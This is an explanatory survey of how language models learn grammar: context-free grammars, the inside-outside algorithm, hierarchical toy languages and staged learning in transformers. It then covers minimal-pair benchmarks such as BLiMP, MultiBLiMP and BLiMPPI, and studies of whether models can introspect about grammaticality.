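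A table of word pairs doesn't record word order, which is its most serious limit for learning grammar. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same pairs of words. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb occurs with both "cabinet" and "keys". A model can learn from co-occurrence that "keys" is plural and that "are" goes with plurals, but not which of the two nouns is the subject.

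## Theory: how sentence structure can be learned from word sequences

To find the subject of "The keys to the cabinet are", a model has to identify how the words group into phrases. Ordinary text doesn't mark phrases, so the model must infer them. To study how this could work, theorists use artificial languages, where they know every phrase because they wrote the grammar that generated it.

### Grammars that generate trees

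A context-free grammar is a set of rules that rewrite hidden symbols into strings of symbols until only words remain. The hidden symbols correspond to types of phrase, and the rewriting steps form a tree with the words as its leaves. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) also gives each rule a probability. Here is a small one:

| Hidden symbol | Possible rewritings, with probabilities |
|---|---|
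| Sentence (S) | NP VP (1) |
| Noun phrase (NP) | NP PP (0.2), children (0.3), pirates (0.3), telescopes (0.2) |
| Verb phrase (VP) | V NP (0.7), VP PP (0.3) |
| Prepositional phrase (PP) | P NP (1) |
| Verb (V) | saw (1) |
| Preposition (P) | with (1) |

This grammar can generate "children saw pirates with telescopes" with two different trees, so the string is ambiguous. The rule VP → VP PP attaches "with telescopes" to the seeing, so the children have the telescopes. The rule NP → NP PP attaches it to the pirates.

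The rule NP → NP PP is recursive because NP appears on both sides. Noun phrases can therefore grow without limit, and a PCFG can relate words at any distance. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) gives this as an advantage over simpler models of text. To handle agreement, we could split NP into a singular and a plural symbol. The rule "plural NP → plural NP PP" would then make "keys to the cabinet" plural, like "keys", and this phrase would be next to the verb phrase in the tree however many words separate "keys" from "are".

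### The inside-outside algorithm

Long sentences can have too many possible trees to list. The inside-outside algorithm avoids listing them by calculating a result once for each stretch of words and reusing it. The inside pass works upwards from single words. For every stretch and every hidden symbol, it calculates the probability that the symbol generates exactly those words. For rules that produce two symbols, the inside probability of symbol A for words i to j is

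α(A, i, j) = Σ P(A → B C) α(B, i, k) α(C, k+1, j)

The sum covers every pair of symbols B and C and every place k where the stretch could divide. For a single word, α(A, i, i) is the probability of the rule that rewrites A as that word.

In the example, the inside probability of "pirates with telescopes" as a noun phrase is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012. "Saw pirates with telescopes" can form a verb phrase in two ways. Combining "saw" with the long noun phrase gives 0.7 × 1 × 0.012 = 0.0084. Combining "saw pirates" (0.7 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.21) with "with telescopes" (0.2) gives 0.3 × 0.21 × 0.2 = 0.0126. The total is 0.021, and multiplying by 0.3 for "children" gives 0.0063 for the sentence. The tree in which the children have the telescopes accounts for 60% of the sentence's probability.

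The outside pass works down from the whole sentence. It calculates the probability of all the words around a stretch, with a given symbol filling the gap:

β(A, i, j) = Σ P(B → C A) α(C, k, i−1) β(B, k, j) + Σ P(B → A C) α(C, j+1, k) β(B, i, k)

The first sum covers the cases where A is the right-hand branch of its parent B, and the second covers those where A is the left-hand branch. The calculation starts from β(S, 1, n) = 1 for a sentence of n words. Multiplying α by β gives the probability of generating the sentence with that phrase in it. For "pirates with telescopes" as a noun phrase, β is 0.7 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the product is 0.012 × 0.21 = 0.00252, which is 40% of 0.0063, as expected.

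The outside pass can also predict a missing word. If "children ___ pirates" is a complete sentence, the toy grammar allows only "saw". In "children ___ pirates saw telescopes", it allows only "with". The words next to the gap are the same in both, so the prediction has to come from the structure of the whole sentence.

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, proved that no method predicts missing words better than inside-outside if the text comes from a PCFG. They also designed a transformer that runs the algorithm, but it needs about 1,600 attention heads per layer for a realistic English grammar with 1,600 hidden symbols. BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, has 12 per layer. An approximate version with 15 heads per layer lost less than a tenth of the parsing accuracy. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling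 in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) gives a construction for next-word prediction, but only for grammars of fixed depth. These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

### Grouping phrases as if they were synonyms

The inside-outside algorithm requires the grammar's rules, and a language model starts without them. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, worked out how a learner could discover the rules from sentences alone. They used the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of PCFGs in which every sentence has a tree of the same shape. Each level of the tree has a vocabulary of v symbols. Each hidden symbol has m equally likely, randomly chosen rules, each of which rewrites it as a string of s symbols from the level below. No string can come from more than one parent symbol.

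Their central idea extends Harris's comparison of "oculist" and "eye-doctor" from words to phrases. Once the hidden symbol that produced a string is known, the string gives no further information about the rest of the sentence. All strings produced by the same symbol must therefore have the same statistical relation to the rest of the sentence. A learner can group strings by this relation, treat each group as a single symbol, and repeat the process one level up.

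As a small example, take a language of four-letter sentences with two hidden symbols. A produces "ab" or "ca", and B produces "bc" or "aa", with equal probability. A sentence consists of A A, A B or B B, also with equal probability. The learner sees only strings such as "abca" and "cabc". Suppose a sentence starts with "ab". Only A produces "ab", so the second half is equally likely to be A or B. If it is A, the last letter is "b" or "a", and if it is B, the last letter is "c" or "a". The same calculation for each pair gives:

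| First two letters | Last letter is a | Last letter is b | Last letter is c |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| ca | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| bc | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| aa | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The learner can find the two groups by comparing the rows. Comparing the letters would be misleading, since "ab" looks more like "aa" than like "ca". The learner can now rewrite "abca" as A A and "cabc" as A B. If the sentences were longer, it could compare pairs such as A A and A B in the same way to find the next level of symbols.

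A real learner has to estimate these percentages from a limited number of sentences. If only eight sentences start with "ab", there is a 10% chance that none of them ends in "b", which would make "ab" look like a product of B. With 40 such sentences, the chance falls to about one in 100,000.

Correlations between tokens are weaker when their nearest common ancestor is higher in the tree, because more random choices of rules come between them. Cagnetta and Wyart calculated that a learner can use correlations through an ancestor ℓ levels up once the number of training sentences exceeds about

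P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

With 32 symbols per level, eight rules per symbol and strings of two symbols, the threshold is about 340 sentences for the first level, 22,000 for the second and 1.4 million for the third. A three-level language has 67 million possible sentences. Adding a fourth level raises that number to about 1.1 quadrillion, but raises the threshold only to 89 million. A learner that discovers the hidden symbols therefore needs far less data than one that memorises whole sentences.

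In Cagnetta and Wyart's experiments, the prediction loss of transformers fell in steps, at roughly the predicted amounts of training data. Models that received only part of the context stopped improving at the corresponding step. To check what the networks had learned, the researchers used convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring inputs layer by layer and apply the same weights at every position. When they replaced a string with another generated from the same hidden symbol, the activations of the deeper layers hardly changed in networks trained on more data than the threshold. The activations did change when the replacement came from a different hidden symbol, so these layers encoded the symbol rather than the particular string generated from it.

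Part of the theory also applies to natural text. In lines from Shakespeare and articles from Wikipedia, correlations between characters decline as a power of the distance between them. From the rate of this decline in Shakespeare, Cagnetta and Wyart predicted that doubling the length of context a model can use requires about seven times as much text, and the learning curves of transformers fitted this prediction. This result supports the link between the amount of data and the range of usable context, but it does not show that the models had discovered phrases.

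### When the shape of the tree varies

In the Random Hierarchy Model, all trees have the same shape, so a token's position always determines which other tokens it is grouped with. Because natural sentences lack this regularity, *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) gives each hidden symbol rules of two lengths, some producing pairs and others triples.

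This creates ambiguity, which the researchers controlled with one number, f, the fraction of all possible pairs, and of all possible triples, that the rules can produce. Each symbol has m₂ = fv rules for pairs and m₃ = fv² rules for triples. If "abc" is a valid triple, the probability that "ab" is also a valid pair is f, so a learner that finds "abc" in a sentence can't tell for certain whether it is one phrase or parts of two. Parley and colleagues compare this to English sentences in which "the complex houses" looks like a noun phrase until later words show that "houses" is the verb. When f is small, the rest of the sentence resolves the ambiguity, but when f is large, many whole sentences have several valid trees with different symbols at the root.

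Parley and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns to name the root symbol of a sentence from examples labelled with the correct answer. It uses the root's correlations with each pair of neighbouring tokens and with each triple. When the vocabulary is large, pairs that share a parent correlate much more strongly with the root than pairs that are neighbours by accident. The algorithm keeps the strongly correlated pairs and groups them by the pattern of their correlations, and each group corresponds to one parent.

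A triple such as "abc" might correlate with the root only because it contains the valid pair "ab" or "bc", so the algorithm subtracts the contribution of both pairs and assigns what remains to the group it matches best. With these rules, it finds every stretch of text that a hidden symbol could have produced, then treats those symbols as the tokens of the next level. Some of these matches are false, but Parley and colleagues proved that the effect of these errors becomes negligible as the vocabulary grows, and that the algorithm recovers the rules if it has accurate correlations.

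The amount of data this takes depends on the weakest correlation the algorithm needs. For a grammar with L levels, the number of labelled sentences grows as

P\* ∝ (2/p²)^(L−1) v m₃ m₂^(L−1)

where p is the probability that a symbol produces a pair. With three levels and a fixed f, this is proportional to v⁵, so doubling the vocabulary multiplies the data needed by 32. If f shrinks as 1/v, which keeps ambiguity low, it is proportional to v², and doubling the vocabulary multiplies the data needed by only four. For a given number of rules, each extra level multiplies the requirement by a constant, but it also multiplies the typical sentence length. The data needed therefore grows as a power of sentence length, while the number of possible sentences grows exponentially.

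The formula describes the algorithm, and Parley and colleagues conjectured that it also describes deep networks. To test this, they trained convolutional networks with different vocabularies and divided the amount of training data by the amount the formula predicted they would need. The learning curves then coincided at both low and intermediate ambiguity. At high ambiguity, the loss settled at the lowest value any method could reach. Transformers followed the same scaling in the low-ambiguity tests, which used two and three levels.

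They also built a network whose layers mirrored the inside algorithm, so it had the possible branchings built in. Its data requirement grew at the same rate, but with three levels it needed far fewer sentences than a transformer. In these languages, built-in knowledge of trees greatly reduces the data a learner needs, but a learner can acquire the rules without it.

### Plateaus in learning

Language models don't receive labelled roots. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) used the same kind of grammar but trained transformers only to predict the last token of a sentence. The grammar had three levels, eight symbols per level and 1,872 possible tree shapes. The test used only the largest shape, in which every symbol produces a triple and the sentence has 27 tokens.

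This shape alone allows more than 10¹⁶ sentences. By the last checkpoint that Parley analysed, a transformer had processed about 268 million sentences of all shapes. About one in 8,000 of these, or roughly 33,000, had the test shape. A model can't memorise sentences it hasn't processed, so predicting new ones well requires some use of the rules.

During training, the loss fell in steps separated by plateaus. Parley predicted the loss at each plateau from the part of the grammar a model must have learned to reach it, and trained linear probes to check which hidden symbols the activations encoded at each plateau.

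| Plateau | Context that improves the prediction | Newly encoded hidden symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Tokens 25 and 26, without knowing whether the last phrase is a pair or a triple | None |
| 1b | Tokens 25 and 26, as the start of a triple | The parent of tokens 22–24 |
| 2 | Tokens 19–26 | The parent of tokens 19–21 |
| 3 | The whole sentence | The symbol above tokens 1–9 |

The step from 1a to 1b shows how recognising one phrase can resolve an ambiguity in the next. Once the model encodes tokens 22–24 as a complete phrase, it can rule out that the previous phrase ends at token 25, which would leave only the pair of tokens 26 and 27. The prediction improves even though it still uses the same two tokens.

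Parley trained transformers with six and twelve layers. In both, the symbol above tokens 1–9 became readable by the middle layer, and the later layers gradually improved the prediction of the last token. Inside-outside requires this order, first building phrases and then using them to work out what belongs in the gap. Researchers have found a similar division between layers in models of natural language. When all the training sentences had the same tree shape, a three-layer transformer was enough, and each layer handled one level of the grammar. With varied shapes, Parley could not get a three-layer model to reach the last plateau, even after about 10 million training steps. Parley obtained these results by experiment and did not derive how much data each stage needs.

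Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, found two stages of learning in a model trained on text from a grammar designed to resemble English documents, containing statements and questions. After about 4,000 training steps, the model assigned nearly all its probability to tokens that the grammar allowed. The distances between its activations matched distances in the parse tree only later, when a probe of the middle layers recovered about 90% of the tree's links.

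However, some grammars produce no plateaus. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, gave rules unequal probabilities and varied how many rules each symbol used often. Their sentences had four tokens, and transformers had to predict the last one. In dense grammars, where the number of commonly used rules per symbol grows with the vocabulary, transformers first learned the relation between the last two tokens. They began to use the first two only after about a thousand times as much training. Training time grew in proportion to the vocabulary size V for the first stage and to V³ for the second. In sparse grammars, where each symbol commonly uses only a few rules, transformers learned all levels of the grammar in a single step, and the training time grew roughly as the square root of V.

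### What trained transformers compute

Earlier researchers focused on what trained models compute, and some used harder grammars. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on artificial languages with seven levels and sentences of up to 729 tokens. The hardest language has more than 10⁸⁰ sentences but only three different tokens, so short stretches are extremely ambiguous. Given the first 50 tokens of a new sentence, the models could usually finish it without breaking the grammar's rules.

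A linear probe of the last layer identified the hidden symbols above each token. In the hardest language, its accuracy fell from 100% at the lowest level to 86% near the root. In a version of GPT-2 with a newer method of encoding word order, accuracy was at least 93% at every level. In an untrained network, it ranged from 45% to 71%. Information about a phrase was concentrated around its last token, where a model reading left to right first has the whole phrase.

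The attention heads also showed a pattern that fits the inside recursion. To calculate α(A, i, j), a model at position j has to combine a phrase that ends there with the phrase before it, which ends at position k, so it needs to copy information from k. After subtracting the average effect of distance, Allen-Zhu and Li found extra attention from tokens at the end of a phrase to the end of the neighbouring phrase. They took this as evidence that GPT-2 works similarly to the inside-outside algorithm. However, the algorithm can be implemented in very many ways, and neither probes nor attention patterns can prove that the model uses this information to choose its next token.

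Zhao and colleagues trained models to fill in missing words in text generated from a grammar of English. The words in this text were related only through the grammar, so a probe could not recover the trees by relying on meaning. A linear probe recovered trees from a twelve-layer model with an accuracy score (F1) of 71 out of 100. Even the inside-outside algorithm scored only 82, because the grammar leaves many sentences ambiguous. A probe of the input embeddings scored less than 41. The researchers also used a linear probe to estimate the algorithm's probabilities for individual phrases from the model. The correlation between these estimates and the true values was 0.88 for two-word phrases but only 0.51 for ten-word phrases. These models seem to parse approximately, and more accurately over short stretches than long ones.

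### Parallel learning and deep recursion

The grammars of Cagnetta, Wyart and Parley have a fixed number of levels and no recursion. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) studied grammars that can be recursive. They divided each grammar into subgrammars, such as the part that generates everything inside a noun phrase. They proved that, throughout training, a model's excess loss (its loss above the lowest possible value) is the sum of its excess losses on the subgrammars.

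The sum alone doesn't determine the order of learning, since a model could master one subgrammar before starting on another. In the experiments, small transformers improved on all the subgrammars at the same time. Schulz and colleagues proved that this must happen if improving on one subgrammar never makes the model worse on the others. They suspect their models met this condition because the models were large relative to the grammars.

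Schulz and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why this result differs from the plateaus above. Cagnetta and Wyart's languages have no recursion, and their models predict only the last token, so progress depends on using text from farther and farther back. Schulz and colleagues trained their models to predict every token. Sparsity may also contribute, because hand-written grammars usually have few rules per symbol, like the grammars that Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta's transformers learned in a single step.

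In a recursive grammar, a model's errors accumulate each time a rule is reused within a sentence. Consider a grammar in which S becomes "x" with probability p and "(S and S)" otherwise. On average, each S produces 2(1 − p) further copies of S. If the model makes the same errors wherever S occurs, its average excess loss per sentence is proportional to 1/(2p − 1). Reducing p from 0.9 to 0.6 therefore makes this loss four times as large, even though the rules stay the same.

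The models also made more errors on nesting deeper than was common in their training data. Schulz and colleagues tested a transformer trained on nested brackets with two kinds of long input. Errors stayed low when brackets opened and closed repeatedly without nesting deeper, but grew with depth when each bracket opened inside the last, even though the correct probabilities for the next token were the same in both cases. The model had learned an approximation of the rule that works at ordinary depths but not at greater ones. Schulz and colleagues suspect that suitable weights exist but gradient descent fails to find them.

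### How these grammars differ from natural language

The theory relies on random rules because they almost always leave correlations for a learner to find. Parley and colleagues point out that rules chosen to cancel these correlations would make learning practically impossible for long sentences. The theory therefore covers typical grammars from a random family, but English grammar was not drawn at random. The rules of natural languages also have very unequal probabilities, and phrases in the same sentence can differ greatly in depth. In some respects, English is easier than the artificial languages. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with only about 100,000 weights could learn a grammar extracted from parsed English sentences, which are shorter and less ambiguous than their own test strings.

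Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, tested how well a tree can approximate real text. They built models that combine the vectors of neighbouring tokens step by step along a tree and learn the hidden features from data. On simple children's stories, these models predicted the next token about as well as possible from contexts of up to about eight tokens, but fell behind deep transformers with longer contexts. Das and colleagues note that better training methods might close some of this gap. Context-free rules also can't describe every construction in natural languages, though they cover most.

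The artificial grammars also lack meaning. In the toy grammar at the start of this section, there is a 60% probability that the children have the telescopes. Replacing "telescopes" with "children" doesn't change this probability, because the probability of attaching a phrase doesn't depend on the words in it. English speakers know that people see things with telescopes, which helps them choose between the two trees. Meaning could help a language model learn grammar in the same way, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a correct prediction relies on grammar or meaning.

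The proof that a learner can recover the rules when tree shapes vary also assumes that the learner receives a label for the root of each tree. Neither children nor language models get these labels. Parley's experiments suggest that word prediction can replace them, but no one has proved that it can.

In all these languages, a learner that ignores the tree predicts less accurately. But natural text often fits a simpler rule as well as it fits a hierarchical one. Most of the yes/no questions that children hear, for example, fit both. Cagnetta and Wyart cite experiments in which the training text fitted both a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical rule, and neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical one. The theory explains how a network can discover phrases when they improve its predictions, but not why it would prefer a hierarchical rule when a simpler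 one works just as well.

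## Tests of grammatical behaviour

Making the verb agree with the nearest noun gives the correct form in most sentences, so researchers look for sentences where this shortcut fails. They usually test models on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect and in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

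### How to score a minimal pair

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" begin with the same five words. These contribute the same factor to both products, so we can ignore them. Here are some invented probabilities for the remaining words:

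| Word | Version with "are" | Version with "is" |
|---|---|---|
| are / is | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| on | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| the | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| table | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Product | 0.000048 | 0.0000192 |

The grammatical version is 2.5 times as probable, so this model gets the pair right, even though both versions are very improbable. The natural logarithm of the ratio, here 0.92, measures how strong the preference is. A model's accuracy is the percentage of pairs it gets right, and random guessing would score 50%.

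Researchers can also compare only the two verbs, which gives a ratio of 3 in this example. This method sometimes disagrees with comparing whole sentences. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a large collection of English minimal pairs, uses the example "The cats are numerous". Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.04 after "The cats" and "are" only 0.03, so that comparing the verbs favours the wrong one. If "numerous" then has a probability of 0.001 after "are" and 0.0001 after "is", the grammatical sentence is still 7.5 times as probable as the ungrammatical one. On BLiMP as a whole, the two methods gave similar results.

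### From agreement to a wider range of grammar

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg tested subject-verb agreement on Wikipedia sentences in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that help it keep information over long stretches of text. The researchers trained one LSTM to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and it was wrong 0.83% of the time. Another, trained only to predict the next word, chose the wrong verb form 6.78% of the time.

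The word-predicting network had an error rate of 6.78%, which is high for this task. A network that had to predict the verb's number from only the nouns before the verb was wrong in less than 5% of cases. In the hardest sentences, which had several attractors, the word-predicting network did worse than chance. A much larger language model from Google made errors in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and his colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn this kind of rule.

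Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, reached a more positive conclusion. Their LSTM was trained only to predict words, but on the same test it did almost as well as the 2016 network that had learned from labelled verbs. They credited careful tuning but did not identify which change made the difference.

In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model can choose "bark" because it associates barking with dogs rather than neighbourhoods. To remove this shortcut, Gulordava and colleagues replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical type. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", and the model had to prefer "finds" to "find". They tested models in four languages and also gave the Italian sentences to native speakers. The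 table also includes a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it by counting word sequences.

| | Original sentences | Nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Italian: 5-gram model | 63.9% | 52.8% |
| Italian: LSTM | 92.1% | 85.5% |
| Italian: native speakers | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| English: LSTM | 81.0% | 74.1% |

The LSTM did worse on nonsense sentences than on the originals, but Italian speakers' scores dropped by nearly as much. Some sentences become ambiguous without meaning. In the Italian for "orchard of rules truly pedestrian", both the people and the model tended to attach "pedestrian" to the rules instead of the orchard. A lower score on nonsense sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the grammatical rule. The English result is less reliable because it rests on only 41 original sentences and their nonsense versions.

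BLiMP extended the method beyond agreement. Its 67 sets of 1,000 pairs cover 12 areas of English grammar. Warstadt and colleagues generated the sentences from templates, using a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. The table compares a 5-gram model, GPT-2 and individual people in six of these areas.

| Area | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 60.3% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
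| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 47.9% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him. | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. | 64.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 45.5% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 53.5% | 71.3% | 86.6% |
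| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2% | 70.6% | 84.9% |
| All 12 areas | | | 61.2% | 81.5% | 88.6% |

Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" that normally need a negation, a question or a similar context. Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word can't move out of. GPT-2 was nearly as accurate as individual people on agreement but much less accurate on islands and quantifiers. Its accuracy on agreement fell by 22 percentage points when an attractor came between the subject and the verb.

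### What the literature shows as a whole

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) is a systematic review of this research. From 636 candidate articles that had appeared by the end of July 2025, it includes the 337 that tested what transformers learn about syntax, and it records 3,074 results. Some of those results come from reading internal activations, but all the results below come from tests of behaviour.

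Twenty-five of the articles reported BLiMP scores, which averaged 72%. The best model, a variant of BERT called RoBERTa-large, matched or beat people in seven of the 11 categories the review compared. The median score was above 85% in every agreement category. It was below 75% for binding, quantifiers, island effects, negative polarity items and two areas about which verbs fit which sentence patterns. Graichen and colleagues conclude that models do better on formal syntax than where syntax meets meaning. Ellipsis is an exception, perhaps because BLiMP includes only a few easy cases.

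Models that did well in one category also tended to do well in the others. The review takes this as a sign of general syntactic ability rather than separate skills for separate constructions. Larger models and models trained on more text generally scored higher.

Beyond standard benchmarks, the review by Graichen and colleagues covers 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies in 113 languages. They used a regression to separate the effects of the language, the type of model and the grammatical phenomenon. They ranked languages on a five-level scale of digital support, which is how much text and how many language tools are available. Each step up the scale added about 7 points to accuracy, so the estimated gap between the lowest and highest levels is more than 25 points.

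These averages mostly describe old models. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results in the database, and much of the rest comes from GPT-2. The BLiMP average also includes very small models, which helps explain why it is lower than GPT-2's score from 2019. Most of the articles (69%) studied only English.

### Scores of newer models

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) tested 42 models on more than 128,000 minimal pairs in 101 languages. All the pairs test whether a verb agrees with its subject in number, person or gender. The researchers made each pair by taking a real sentence with grammatical annotations and changing the form of one word. They also used the annotations to check that a mismatch is an error in each language. In Turkish, for example, plural subjects often take singular verbs, so a model that prefers the singular verb isn't making a mistake.

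Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMPPI*, built a similar test of negative polarity items in 33 languages, with 12,866 pairs. The two tests had several models in common:

| Model | Agreement, English | Agreement, 101 languages | Polarity items, English | Polarity items, 33 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 99.0% | 90.2% | 99.1% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 98.6% | 90.2% | 99.1% | 97.9% |
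| Aya, 32 billion | 98.4% | 86.4% | 98.6% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 98.3% | 85.3% | 98.6% | 88.7% |

Polarity items were among the hardest parts of BLiMP for earlier models. These models now get almost all of them right in English, while a 5-gram model scored only 62.3% on the same pairs. The scores are not directly comparable with GPT-2's on BLiMP, where every polarity pair tests only the word "ever".

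Results are much weaker in languages with little text online. On the 60% of MultiBLiMP's languages that are rarest on the web, no large multilingual model averaged more than about 81%. But in 14 languages, small models trained only on that language did significantly better than all the large ones. This suggests that the large models had too little text in these languages, or that training on other languages interfered, rather than that the grammar is too hard for a network to learn.

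Training a model to be a chatbot also seems to lower its grammatical accuracy. Gemma 3 averaged 90.2% on MultiBLiMP after learning only to predict text, and 85.8% after the further training that turned it into a chatbot. Other model families showed a similar decline. The grammatical ability that the test measures therefore comes from learning to predict text.

Agreement is one of the easier parts of grammar, and *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes MultiBLiMP, which tests it, as "fairly simple". The paper contrasts MultiBLiMP with a 2023 Japanese benchmark on which models scored as low as 17% for some constructions, far worse than guessing. Broader tests have since been published for other languages. *QFrBLiMP* (2025) tested 77 models on Quebec French and found that larger models were more accurate. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) covers 50 grammatical phenomena in Romanian.

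All the models in the table have public weights and are weaker than the best models of late 2026. Most companies don't give outside researchers access to the probabilities inside their commercial models, so those researchers can't run the standard test on these models.

### Probability is not the same as grammaticality

Grammar is only one of the things that affect a sentence's probability. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, list word frequency, sentence length, plausibility and knowledge of the world among the others. Each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a long grammatical sentence is usually less probable than a short ungrammatical one, and no single cut-off can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) cites several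 studies in which probabilities separated them poorly.

Minimal pairs avoid most of this problem because their sentences are nearly identical. But the words that differ can still have different frequencies. Gulordava and colleagues tested a rule that always picks the verb form that is more common in the training text. It scored 65.9% on the original English sentences, but 42.5% on the nonsense versions. Tokenisation can also bias the result. Jumelet and colleagues found that models were more likely to choose the wrong verb form when the tokeniser split the correct form into more pieces than the wrong one.

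A model can also get pairs right by using a rule that is too narrow. One part of BLiMP tests the fact that "what" needs a gap later in the clause and "that" doesn't allow one. Here are two pairs of this kind, with an asterisk before each ungrammatical sentence:

- Brett knew that many waiters find bread. / \*Brett knew what many waiters find bread.
- Brett knew what many waiters find. / \*Brett knew that many waiters find.

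All the models that Warstadt and colleagues tested did fairly well on pairs like the first and failed on pairs like the second. A simple preference for "that" over "what" would produce this pattern. A researcher who used only the first kind of pair would have concluded that the models knew the rule.

To find out how much models depend on short word sequences, Güven and colleagues split their pairs by whether a 5-gram model got them right. The large multilingual models averaged 94.5% on the pairs that the 5-gram model got right and 87.7% on the rest. The gap was 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model, with one billion weights, and 2.8 points for the one with 27 billion. Larger models seem to depend less on local patterns, but the pairs that the 5-gram model got wrong may be harder for other reasons too, since the negation in them tends to be farther from the polarity item.

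The nearest noun still influences large models. In MultiBLiMP, attractors weakened the preference of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 for the correct verb, and intervening nouns that matched the subject strengthened it. Greater distance between subject and verb did not weaken the preference, as it should have if the models gradually lost information about the subject. The problem therefore seems to be interference from other nouns. People make the same kind of mistake, as the example of "the key to the cabinets" showed.

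Rare and invented words provide a stricter test. Gulordava's nonsense sentences combined familiar words in strange ways, so a model could still have memorised which nouns are plural. Warstadt and colleagues thought GPT-2 was unlikely to do so well on agreement without a general concept of number, but they said that ruling out that possibility would take other evidence, such as tests with made-up words. According to Graichen and colleagues, models often do worse on agreement and binding when the words are rare or invented. This suggests that models' knowledge of grammar is partly tied to particular words.

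The sentences in a benchmark can also be too uniform. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates because the sentences they produce vary little in structure and often have implausible meanings. We may therefore learn little more from a thousand pairs built from one template than from a few dozen. MultiBLiMP and BLiMPPI avoid templates by automatically editing real sentences, but the editing introduces other errors. Speakers of 17 languages checked samples of BLiMPPI's pairs. In 9.6% of their 638 judgements, and 30% of those for English, they found that the pair lacked the intended contrast. Güven and colleagues then corrected or removed the faulty pairs and fixed the systematic errors.

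### Asking a model about grammar

Researchers can also ask a chatbot directly whether a sentence is acceptable, as linguists ask people. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 rated sentences from 80 English and Norwegian sets. It judged two of the English constructions correctly every time. On a third, in which a question applies to both halves of a coordinated phrase ("Which book did Ann buy and Ben read?"), it scored 83% in English but 29% in Norwegian.

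A model's answers to questions about grammar may not reflect the knowledge it uses to predict words. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 models with up to 405 billion weights in two ways. They measured each model's probabilities for minimal pairs, then asked it questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" Both methods gave mostly correct results, but the two often differed in which pairs were difficult.

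Song and colleagues measured the disagreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two methods agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. They found a kappa of about 0.25. For example, if both methods were right 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). With a kappa of 0.25, the two methods would agree on 86.5%, only slightly more.

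The researchers also compared each model's answers with the probabilities of other models. If a model could report on its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one trained in the same way from different random starting weights. The researchers found no evidence of a better match. A chatbot's answer about whether a sentence is grammatical is therefore poor evidence of how it generates its own text.

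In Song and colleagues' tests, models with fewer than 70 billion weights scored higher when the researchers compared probabilities, while larger models scored higher when asked questions. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, compared nine methods in English and Chinese. Two beat the standard comparison of sentence probabilities. One was to place the sentences in a template before measuring their probabilities, and the other was to measure the probability of "yes" as an answer to a question about each sentence. They did best on different grammatical phenomena.

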